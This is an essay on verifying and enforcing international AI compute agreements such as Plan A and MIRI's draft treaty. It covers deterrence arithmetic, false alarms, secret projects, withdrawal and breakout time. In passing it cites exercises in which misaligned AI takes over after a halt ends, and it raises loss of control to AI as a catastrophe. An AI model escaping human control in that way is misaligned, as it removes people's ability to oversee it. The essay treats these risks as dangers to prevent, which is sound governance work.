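A state deciding whether to cheat has to weigh the chance of getting caught. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell model this kind of opponent as a party that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They think this model fits many business, political and diplomatic settings better than the usual assumptions that an opponent either follows the rules or will cheat whatever the risk.

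Their methods guarantee at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor, that the other parties will catch any attempt to cheat. In one method, a party prepares several sealed copies of a calculation and its partner opens all but one, chosen at random. With ten copies, a party that has tampered with one escapes only if its partner leaves that copy sealed, so the deterrence factor is 90%.

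Cankaya applies the idea to states. Cheating does not pay when

chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating.

If a state expects to gain $100 billion from cheating and would lose $300 billion if caught, deterring it requires more than a one-in-three chance of catching it. At 40%, the expected loss is $120 billion, which exceeds the gain. But if the other parties respond to only half the violations they detect, the expected loss falls to $60 billion and the state is better off cheating.

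The calculation changes if a secret project could win lasting dominance over every rival. If a state values that dominance at $10 trillion and thinks the project has a 20% chance of achieving it without interference, the expected gain is $2 trillion. Early detection brings a penalty and also reduces the expected gain, because a project that inspectors stop in time wins nothing. The table shows how large the penalty would have to be to make cheating unprofitable, assuming the other parties always impose it.

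| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed if detection stops the project | Penalty needed if detection comes after the model is finished and copied |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $3.0 trillion | $5.0 trillion |
| 70% | $860 billion | $2.9 trillion |
| 90% | $220 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| 99% | $20 billion | $2.0 trillion |

At a 90% chance of detection, the penalty needed for deterrence is ten times as large if detection comes too late to stop the project, or about a tenth of China's annual economic output. The other parties might also be unable to impose it, since a state that had achieved lasting dominance could ignore sanctions and perhaps defeat an attack. Deterring a state from pursuing a prize of that size therefore depends mostly on stopping the project in time.

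A government's beliefs about superintelligence matter as much as these sums. Scher and colleagues think everybody loses a race to superintelligence, so in their view the $10 trillion prize does not exist. A government that agreed with them would need little deterring, and they want the threat of force for governments that wrongly expect to benefit. A government may also cheat out of fear. If it thinks its rival has a secret project, it may start its own to avoid defeat, even if it would prefer that neither side had one. Inspections reduce that motive if they can show an honest state that its rival is honest too.

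A state that catches another cheating may still have trouble proving it to others. *Calling Out Cheaters* describes this gap in the original cryptographic model, where the honest party knows that its partner cheated but cannot convince a judge. The paper's solution is to give the honest party a certificate that it can publish. Unlike a tip from a spy, monitoring at a declared site could provide similar proof, because an owner that had signed a fingerprint of its data could not later deny having signed it.

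### Most alarms may be false

Aumann and Lindell require that their methods identify a party as a cheater only if it cheated. Monitoring equipment cannot meet that standard. Cankaya notes that a mismatched fingerprint does not show whether the cause was cheating, a random memory error or a mistake in the checking software.

When cheating is rare, even accurate checks produce mostly false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 jobs a year, of which ten break the rules. Their test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs. It will produce nine genuine alarms and about 100 false ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that any one alarm is genuine:

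P(cheating | alarm) = P(alarm | cheating) × P(cheating) ÷ P(alarm) = 0.9 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0109 ≈ 8%.

A second, independent test with the same accuracy would leave eight genuine alarms and one false one, which raises the chance that an alarm is genuine to 89%. Requiring both tests to agree also lets more cheating through, because together they catch 81% of violations instead of 90%. The gain in confidence depends on the two tests failing for different reasons. If half the false alarms came from a fault that also affected the second test, about 50 false alarms would remain, and the chance that an alarm was genuine would be only 14%.

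A cheating state can use a malfunction as an excuse, because the other parties know that most alarms are malfunctions. Cankaya accepts that this weakens deterrence. If a state could explain away four alarms in five, a 90% chance of detection would become an 18% chance of punishment. To deter a state that expected to gain $100 billion by cheating, the penalty would then have to exceed $556 billion instead of $111 billion. But if the parties treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse.

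Cankaya proposes testing the equipment thoroughly before the agreement starts, so that both sides know which faults to expect, and agreeing on the steps that follow an alarm. Each step would require the owner to disclose more, until investigators could tell whether the alarm came from a mistake or deliberate cheating. An alarm would then lead to another check instead of a penalty, and a false alarm would do the owner little harm.

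Blaming a fault also becomes less convincing with repetition. If inspectors check 1,000 jobs, they should expect about ten false alarms at an honest site and about 37 alarms at a site where 3% of the jobs break the rules. The owner could blame any one of those 37 on a fault, but hardly all of them. Counting alarms works well against cheating that continues for months at a declared site. It does not help with a single suspicious building, which produces no long series of results.

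Investigators may also be sure that someone broke the rules but not know who did. An unregistered cluster in a small country could belong to the country's government, a local company or a foreign state that is secretly paying for it. If one of these already has a reputation for cheating, investigators will suspect it first, which makes cheating safer for the others.

### Checks that reassure and checks that spy

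More access for inspectors would resolve many of these doubts, but it would also let them see more of a rival's secrets. Daley draws on three pieces of arms control research to argue that these two effects reinforce each other.

According to Daley, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to arms control because a state needs to see enough of its rival's weapons to know that the rival is complying, but anything it sees could help it win a later war. This problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same building.

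Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why checking compliance exposes more secrets for some technologies than for others. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so a satellite can count them without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who visits one may learn valuable trade secrets. Daley puts AI data centres between the two. They are large and need a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve customers, analyse intelligence and support the armed forces.

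In the third piece, a history of nuclear verification, Nancy Gallagher found that instruments do not settle how much checking is enough. They have known limits and error rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a treaty can use real uncertainty to argue that no amount of checking would be enough.

Daley combines these findings into a loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. The treaty's opponents in the other country cite that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds this up because better analysis reveals more cheating but also extracts more secrets from the same records. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

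Daley's example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Earthquake detectors could not always distinguish an underground test from a natural tremor, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where tremors began. Each visit would also give them a chance to spy. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, including inspection procedures, and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year allowed underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

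No expert could have settled the number of inspections, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. A government cannot use seismology to decide whether 53% is enough, or whether the extra 26 points justify four more visits from foreign inspectors. MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year looks like a similar political judgement.

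Opponents of the ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents emphasised the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasised the practical difficulties. Daley expects the same argument about compute. Someone will always be able to describe another way to hide a training run, and people who want no agreement can present each as proof that verification is impossible.

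In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty, so the standard of proof may depend on what would convince the most doubtful senator whose vote the treaty needs. China's leaders would face no such vote, but their security services would have a say in what foreigners could see.

Daley hopes to slow the loop, since nobody can remove it. Governments could test claimed weaknesses under rules agreed in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication. A panel that both sides trust could examine the sensitive cases and publish its conclusions without the methods. Joint technical work can begin before any treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI moves too fast for a process that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that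 laboratories, chip makers and government agencies could start unofficially.

*Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful. It makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still finds that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement. This finding answers the claim that verification is impossible, but it does not show that governments would accept the access that verification requires. History gives some reason to think they might. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at each other's missile plants, 24 years after they had failed to agree on a few visits a year. Detectors had improved by then, but so had relations between the two governments, which suggests that the loop is strongest when neither side wants an agreement very much.

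Another option is to keep fewer secrets, as Plan A would by publishing AI research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says he would accept independent auditors instead of publication. But he warns that everyone would have to trust the auditors to be honest and competent, and that they would do the job less well if they could not discuss what they saw. Publishing research would still leave military secrets, which governments are least willing to show.

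Friedman makes a related objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Good monitoring would reduce how much rivals must trust each other's word, but they would still have to trust the rules for classifying evidence, the bodies that settle disputes and each other's promises not to use inspections for spying.

### Penalties and mistaken attacks

If the Executive Council proposed by MIRI found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Except in an emergency, members would have to try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa refusals and appeals to the UN Security Council, before using force. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

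The draft sets conditions for using force. The attacker would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the danger was over. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would later review whether the attack had been necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. But the Council needs unanimity, so the United States or China could veto a finding against its own attack.

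Scher and colleagues spell out these threats because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. Their precedents include the UN sanctions on Iran (most of which ended after the 2015 nuclear deal), the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They also cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors.

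In all of these cases, the target was much weaker than the attackers and had no nuclear weapons. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, and a promise not to retaliate would offer little assurance after the bombing. The threat of attack is therefore more believable against a small state than against the two countries most able to run a large secret project.

Iraq also shows the danger of acting on weak evidence. Investigators later concluded that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, so the stockpile that many suspected was already gone when Iraq obstructed inspections in 1998. In 2003, the United States invaded based on confident intelligence assessments about weapons that did not exist. Cankaya mentions that failure as a reason not to escalate over ambiguous technical signs.

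The evidence a government should require before attacking a suspected site depends on how much worse it would be to let a real project continue than to attack an innocent site. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, it should attack only when it is more than 50% sure the project is real. If letting a real project continue would be ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%, and if it would be 100 times as bad, to about 1%. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone could therefore justify attacking on very weak evidence, including a single alarm of the kind that is genuine only 8% of the time. This makes low-risk steps before an attack valuable, because another day of inspection can change the odds far more safely than bombing the site.

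Suspicion can also bias how a government reads the evidence. In the earlier example, one job in a thousand broke the rules, and an alarm had an 8% chance of being genuine. A government that believed its rival was cheating on one job in twenty would put that chance at 83%. Both governments would have done the arithmetic correctly, and each could honestly accuse the other of ignoring the facts. A government might also exaggerate its suspicions to damage a competitor's AI industry. MIRI's draft lets the target complain about such misuse, but only to the same Council.

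If governments wait for near certainty, a competent secret project may finish before they act, and they may never impose sanctions that also hurt their own countries. A smaller penalty can deter better than a severe one if governments are much more likely to impose it. For example, an 80% chance of losing $200 billion is an expected loss of $160 billion, while a 5% chance of losing $2 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion. Daley suggests smaller penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to the other side's markets.

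Plan A offers fewer responses between a complaint and the destruction of computing power. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the work and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that international agreements exist mainly to settle such disputes without a contest of strength. The critic adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a majority opinion among experts known for disagreeing.

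One of the plan's designers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and thought that even a loose arrangement with open research would improve on the present. That may be true, but the plan would require governments to accept much more exposure to each other than they do now. The critic doubts they would agree to that without knowing how they would settle their first serious dispute.

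## Open withdrawal and the collapse of an agreement

A state that loses a dispute over compliance, or expects to lose one, can leave the agreement. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty this way. In December 2002 it removed the inspectors' seals and cameras and sent the inspectors home, and the next month it announced its withdrawal. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that had been under seal, and it tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had counted the rods correctly and knew when the seals came off, but they had no power to stop the extraction or the test.

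Declared chips are also a risk, because a state that withdraws openly could start forbidden research the same week with nearly all of its chips. A secret project would have only the small share that was never counted.

### How likely a breakdown is

In an online discussion of Plan A, a member of the AI Futures Project estimated a roughly 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or become significantly weaker by 2040. The team's estimate for a secret project reaching expert-surpassing AI undetected is 10%. The figures measure different things, because the 10% counts only projects that succeed, while the 50% includes weakened deals, some of which governments might repair before anyone built anything dangerous. The member gave the 50% figure as a rough comparison, without a calculation.

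A 50% chance of breakdown over ten years is about 7% a year if the risk is constant. At that rate, a 30-year halt would have a one-in-eight chance of surviving, and a 50-year halt about 3%. The estimate is therefore a bigger problem for MIRI's proposal, which might have to last for decades, than for Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* calls collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told 80,000 Hours that the agreement breaking down is the second most worrying way for Plan A to fail, after regulators approving a dangerous system by mistake. The cause might have nothing to do with AI. In a war over Taiwan, for example, both sides might stop showing each other their data centres. Each would then fear that the other was racing, and would probably start racing too.

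### What ended New START and the Iran deal

*Introducing Plan A* cites two nuclear agreements as grounds for pessimism. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, and suspended its participation in February 2023, but promised to stay within the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes.

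Verification under New START worked for nine years before the pandemic interrupted it, and the war in Ukraine then kept it from restarting. Doubts about compliance came afterwards. The US government reported that it could not confirm that Russia had stayed below the treaty's warhead limit throughout 2024.

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In May 2018, little more than two years after the deal took effect, President Trump withdrew the United States, objecting that some limits would expire, that the deal did not cover missiles and that inspectors had too little access to military sites. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then openly exceeded them in stages. Verification had again worked, although its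 supposed weakness was one of his reasons for leaving.

Better instruments would probably not have saved either agreement. Cheating did contribute to the collapse of other agreements. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia for five years of building a banned missile. American intelligence had detected the violation, but the two governments never settled the dispute.

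Two failures are also a poor basis for estimating how long agreements last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But that treaty requires most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons they weren't trying to build, whereas a compute agreement would require the two leading AI powers to give up something they want.

### New governments and slow decay

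President Obama made the Iran deal without a Senate vote, so his successor could end it with an announcement. Senate approval would offer only limited protection. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved, by giving six months' notice. Plan A would have to survive American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and probably a change of leader in China, since Xi would turn 87 in 2040.

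The AI Futures Project has seen this kind of failure in its own exercises, where people play governments and companies. Of about 100 games, around ten began with Washington and Beijing already interested in a deal like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average, but he recalls roughly two that failed in a similar way. In one, governments restricted computing power without making research transparent. Safety research advanced little over several years, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The games illustrate how an unproductive halt can give a new government an argument for ending it, but they were too few, and the players shared too many assumptions, to estimate how often this would happen.

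An agreement can also weaken without anyone leaving. Suppose the parties exempt 3% of the chips still monitored each year, for military work one year and medical research the next. After ten years, 26% of the chips would be outside the rules, many times the 1.5% that *Introducing Plan A* estimates a state would hide. Each exemption would be legal and might be reasonable by itself. New START's inspections, for example, ended with a pause that both sides had accepted for good reasons.

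Suspicion could break a deal that both governments want to keep. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling may leave even Beijing unsure where China's chips are. China could then truthfully say it cannot account for them, and Washington would have little reason to believe it.

### Breakout time

The damage from a withdrawal depends largely on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to build the AI that the agreement was meant to prevent once it stops complying. The term comes from nuclear inspections, where it usually means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two or three months. They put it at about a year while the deal was working, and at 12 days by early 2023.

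In Plan A's scenario, the leading developers are a year away from superintelligence when the compute agreement begins, and the monitored stock of chips is then allowed to grow. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates from the Plan A team's figures that the world's stock would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He also uses the team's estimate that every tenfold increase makes the last stage of progress about five times faster. The two tenfold increases by 2033 would therefore make the remaining work about 25 times faster (5 × 5), so it would take about two weeks instead of a year.

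If the agreement stops the production of AI chips and a tenth of the remaining stock fails each year, about 35% will be left after ten years. By the same rule, work that would take a year with the full stock would then take about two. A state could restart production after withdrawing, but an advanced chip plant takes years to build.

The table assumes that methods do not improve while the agreement lasts. Any improvement would shorten every breakout time in it.

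| Chips at withdrawal, compared with the start | If chips set the whole pace | If a tenth of the year is waiting that chips cannot shorten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times as many (Plan A in 2040) | 14 hours | 37 days |
| 100 times as many (Plan A in 2033) | 15 days | 50 days |
| The same number | 1 year | 1 year |
| 35% (ten years without new chips) | 2.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 10% (governments destroy most chips) | 5 years | 4.6 years |

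The last column is based on an objection by a commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips will not speed it up. A project that compressed a year of research into a day would have to get around every such delay at once, with no time to check whether its shortcuts worked. Nobody knows what share of AI research is such waiting, but even if it were only a tenth, a year of research would take more than five weeks instead of 14 hours.

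The 14-hour figure has two other weaknesses. It applies an estimate about tenfold changes to a 10,000-fold change, and it assumes the use of all the world's chips, when a state that withdrew alone would have only its own. Davidson puts China's share of the world's compute at 20% in the scenario's 2040. By the same rule, that share would give China a breakout time of about two days.

The 2033 figure is more plausible. The sixfold estimate the team uses elsewhere, with its range of uncertainty, gives a breakout time of between six days and a month. Kokotajlo's rough guess for 2033 is also about a month.

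### Davidson's objection and the reply

Davidson concludes that Plan A could make a later race much more dangerous than the one it postpones. Besides the compute overhang from the growing stock of chips, the plan would create an overhang of methods. Governments would ban the use of discoveries they judged too dangerous, but the research would be public, so a state that withdrew could use them immediately. More countries and companies would also be able to attempt a rapid advance. Each would have to worry about the others, and a government that thought its rival could reach superintelligence within weeks would have a reason to go first.

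How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an uncontrolled race were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster race could hardly increase the risk. But if a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual, with perhaps a 10% chance of extinction, the overhang could create a new danger.

Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments ban new data centres and chip plants and let methods improve slowly. One reason is that governments that start with few chips can allow more later, but would find it very hard to destroy a huge stock once they had built it. Davidson admits that better methods would leak to secret projects, and that relying on such methods may lead to AI systems whose reasoning people cannot read.

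Kokotajlo accepts that the concern is real and says he would be happy with that version of the plan, but he prefers his own for several reasons. Governments can destroy chips but cannot uninvent a method. New designs are also more likely than larger numbers of familiar systems to make existing safety techniques fail. A big stock of chips would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs. If a safe design needed ten times as much computing, an industry whose chips were multiplying tenfold every year or two could soon make up the difference, while one with a fixed stock would have to do a tenth as much work.

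The first of these reasons works only if somebody really would destroy the chips.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would address the overhang by letting each side destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. New chips would need a regular code from the rival country to keep working, so American chips would stop if China stopped sending the code, and vice versa. Each country would also build its new data centres where the other could seize them if the deal collapsed, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo expects the staff to wreck their own chips first, which would have the same effect.

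Only the chips built since the deal are at risk, so a collapse should return both countries to roughly where they started. The arrangement is also meant to avoid missile attacks on either country's own territory. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and bombing them could easily start a world war. Kokotajlo concedes that seizing sites abroad might also start a war on that scale, and that Canada or Mongolia might refuse to host the sites. He thinks some country would accept, because hosting would bring money and influence.

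To restore the original one-year breakout time, a rival would have to destroy 99% of the chips in 2033 and 99.99% in 2040. The withdrawing state might have secretly disabled the code requirement on some of its chips, or copied its best models elsewhere before withdrawing. It might also send troops to defend its sites abroad, so Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres.

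Davidson's main doubt is whether a government would actually destroy another state's data centres to punish it for breaking the deal. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents the first attack. Here the punishment would itself be the first attack, so the same fear protects the state that broke the deal. If the United States broke it and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own.

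Punishing the United States could also leave China further behind. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. Each country also keeps its old chips in a reserve that the other cannot destroy. If only those reserves survived, the ratio would be ten to one in America's favour. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip plants and robot factories, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

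The threat weakens as economies come to depend on AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that China expects to lose $200 trillion if the United States reaches superintelligence first. If carrying out the threat would cost China $20 trillion, it should act once it thinks the American attempt has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. If dependence on AI has raised that cost to $100 trillion, China should wait until the chance exceeds 50%. With a breakout time of two weeks, China might not become that sure in time.

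Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to do serious economic damage, so that nobody does it over a tariff. He also describes how the threat could fail. In his scenario, a new American president favours AI, safety research has made real progress, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are unconvinced but think things will probably turn out well, so they let the United States go ahead rather than wreck the world economy to stop it. He thinks even this would be better than the present course, because people would have had years to examine the evidence.

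A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan worries that governments might use the threat to destroy AI chips for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on these chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' stocks of them. Leaders would also have to consider that the other side might have an erratic president. Before signing, a government would have to weigh a vague danger from AI against giving the other side a definite power to cripple its economy.

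Enforcement becomes harder again once a third power catches up. If Europe built some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would need China's help to destroy them all, and China might act with Europe instead.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres without a human order when they detect a violation. This would make the threat faster to carry out and more believable, but false alarms would do far more harm. A system with a 1% chance each year of acting by mistake would have almost a 10% chance of doing so within a decade.

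### Sabotage without an agreement

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrent that doesn't need a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI sabotages the attempt, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and eventually with strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the result could be stable if governments make clear how they would escalate, keep data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres. Since the threat doesn't depend on inspectors, it could survive the end of an agreement.

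The threat to sabotage a rival's project is more credible than mutually assured compute destruction in one respect: a cyberattack on a single project would not automatically cost the attacker its own data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states facing a rival's imminent dominance would have very strong incentives to attack, and that states cannot currently prevent either sabotage or a well-resourced strike. It leaves the matter open, because nobody knows which methods states would be willing to use or how far defences will improve.

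Making the threat believable is also difficult. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for signals of resolve that are clear but flexible enough for cases where governments disagree about who did what. It adds that a government must send these signals without revealing how vulnerable it is. Secret sabotage may also fail as a warning, because a victim that mistakes it for an equipment fault may simply repair the damage and carry on.

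The danger of escalation is hard to judge because no government has said clearly what it would treat as an act of war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a lead of several months might give one state a huge advantage and so provoke attacks on its AI infrastructure. The victim's response would depend on how much its armed forces relied on that infrastructure. After several years of Plan A they might rely on it almost entirely, and an attack that would have been a serious provocation in 2026 could then look like the start of an invasion.

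A state that expected sabotage could make it less effective by spreading its chips over many sites or putting them underground, though this would make them less efficient. By the fivefold rule, destroying nine-tenths of the state's chips would turn a one-year project into a five-year one. But if the stock had first grown 10,000-fold, the state could finish the project in about three days with the surviving tenth. Sabotage is therefore a much better backup for an agreement that keeps chips scarce than for one that lets their number grow.

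### States that never join

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. The treaty survived because a few more nuclear powers did not defeat its purpose. An agreement to prevent superintelligence might fail if even one country stayed out and built it.

For the first few years, outsiders would have trouble getting enough chips, since the United States, China and their close partners control nearly all production. *Introducing Plan A* offers other countries access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth if they follow the rules, though they would have little real say in those rules. It calls their membership a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

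That would become less true as the plan went on. According to figures Forethought cites, countries other than the United States and China would own 12% of the world's compute before the deal and 45% by 2040. Together they would have more than either of the two governments making the rules. They might then demand a vote, and China would probably resist any system in which America's allies could outvote it.

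Better methods would also reduce the number of chips an outsider needs. In the earlier worked example, building AI that surpasses experts would take 150 million H100e when the deal begins. If methods improved threefold a year, a country with 100,000 H100e could build it after about seven years. Plan A's public research would help that country keep up. If the country had never joined the agreement, inspectors would have no right to visit it.

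### What a failed agreement leaves behind

Suppose Plan A takes effect in 2030 and collapses at the start of 2033. With a breakout time of two weeks, superintelligence arrives in January 2033 instead of 2031, so the agreement has delayed it by about two years. But the last stage, in which people could notice that something was going wrong and stop, has shrunk from a year to two weeks. If the number of chips and the quality of methods had stayed fixed, superintelligence would arrive in 2034, and the last stage would still take a year.

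The effects of a collapse also depend on what people did with the extra time. Kokotajlo expects researchers would understand AI better after several years of open study and the public would be better prepared, so he thinks a collapse would leave the world no worse off than if there had been no deal. That is plausible if most of the data centres built since the deal are destroyed. If they survive, the race would be much faster, and better understanding would have to make up for the added danger. Some of that understanding may be of little use to people who have only days to apply it.

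The United States would also have lost much of its lead. Under Plan A, China gains a larger share of the world's chips and can read American research. Destroying the new data centres would restore the American advantage in chips, but China would keep the methods it had learned and probably much of the chip-making technology. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory in the race that followed would probably produce a single global dictator. But he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. Chinese officials could instead fear American dominance, since the United States would still have more chips.

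If a halt like MIRI's collapsed, China would have learned little from American laboratories, because they would have stopped advancing, and neither side would have a vast new stock of chips. But safety researchers would have had only older models to study.

The inventory of chips would also go out of date after a collapse. Iran cut back the International Atomic Energy Agency's access in 2021 and removed some of the agency's cameras in 2022, and the agency later said that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Governments that wanted to revive a compute agreement might likewise have to count the chips again, after the state had had ample opportunity to hide some. They could reduce the damage by putting some duties in separate agreements. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

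## Weighing the remaining risks against having no agreement

An agreement that misses some chips and may one day collapse can still be better than none. Analysts compare the chance of disaster under such an agreement, allowing for its failures, with the chance if states keep competing. People who expect the same amount of cheating often reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how dangerous the competition is.

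### The comparison as a formula

Let R be the chance of a catastrophe without an agreement, where "catastrophe" covers human extinction, permanent loss of control to AI and lasting dictatorship. With an agreement, a secret project may succeed (chance s), the agreement may collapse (chance c), or it may hold (chance 1 − s − c). Each outcome carries its own chance of catastrophe, written R_s, R_c and R_h. H is the harm that the agreement itself does, expressed as the extra chance of catastrophe that would be equally bad. Then

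risk with an agreement = s × R_s + c × R_c + (1 − s − c) × R_h + H,

and the agreement is worth having if this total is lower than R.

The table applies the formula to the views of a worried reader, who thinks an AI race is very dangerous, and a sceptic, who does not. The 10% and 50% figures are the AI Futures Project's rough estimates for Plan A. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Input | Worried reader | Sceptic |
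|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe without an agreement (R) | 60% | 5% |
| Secret project succeeds (s) | 10% | 10% |
| Catastrophe if it does (R_s) | 80% | 10% |
| Agreement collapses (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Catastrophe if it does (R_c) | 60% | 10% |
| Catastrophe if the agreement holds (R_h) | 15% | 2% |
| Harm from the agreement itself (H) | 2 points | 2 points |
| **Total risk with an agreement** | **46%** | **8.8%** |

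The worried reader and the sceptic expect the same amount of cheating and the same chance of collapse. But the agreement lowers the risk from 60% to 46% by the worried reader's estimates and raises it from 5% to 8.8% by the sceptic's, so only the worried reader should sign.

With the other inputs fixed, the worried reader would change their mind only if the chance of a secret success rose from 10% to 32%, or the chance of collapse from 50% to 81%. Collapse accounts for 30 of the 46 points, so halving its chance would lower the total by about 11 points, compared with about three for halving the chance of a secret success. On these figures, a government with limited money and attention should put more of both into keeping the agreement in force than into finding the last hidden chips.

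The sceptic's verdict depends mainly on how a collapse of the agreement would affect the risk. The table assumes that a collapse would double it, because a compute overhang would make the new race faster. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an independent review, questions that assumption. It expects the danger to depend heavily on how well people understand AI safety when the race restarts, which should have improved by then. If the sceptic put the risk after a collapse at 3% instead of 10%, the total risk with the agreement would fall to 5.3%, close to the risk without one. Cutting the agreement's own harm from two percentage points to one would then make the agreement the less risky option.

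Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project roughly estimates that humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI in a race, and that the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A is about 15%. The 15% is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance that the deal breaks down. If half of all deals failed and each failure restarted a race with a 50% chance of catastrophe, those failures alone would create a 25% chance of catastrophe. The 15% makes sense if many breakdowns would be mild, or if it describes a deal that lasts.

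The verdict also depends on what governments would do without an agreement. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the alternatives the AI Futures Project considered. In Plan B, the United States sabotages its rivals to buy time. In Plan C, it uses up its lead on safety work shortly before superintelligence. Plan D is an all-out race, and Plan S is a complete shutdown. The worried reader's 60% risk applies to something like Plan D. If Plan C would lower it to 45%, an agreement with a 46% risk would be no improvement.

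### Accepting some cheating to gain a decade

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". A reader of its blog described the plan as a trade in which the United States gives up some of its lead in exchange for several years of safety research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave the agreement. *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1's overview of the plan, goes through possible failures, such as a harmful AI design getting past every safeguard, and reports that the planners consider the status quo worse in each case.

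That answer depends on the planners' view of the status quo, which the sceptic in the table rejects. For people who accept that view, the harder question is why the delay should last only a decade. Besides the risk of collapse and the chips that governments fail to find, *Introducing Plan A* mentions dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. These dangers add up the longer governments delay AI, and eventually further delay does more harm than good.

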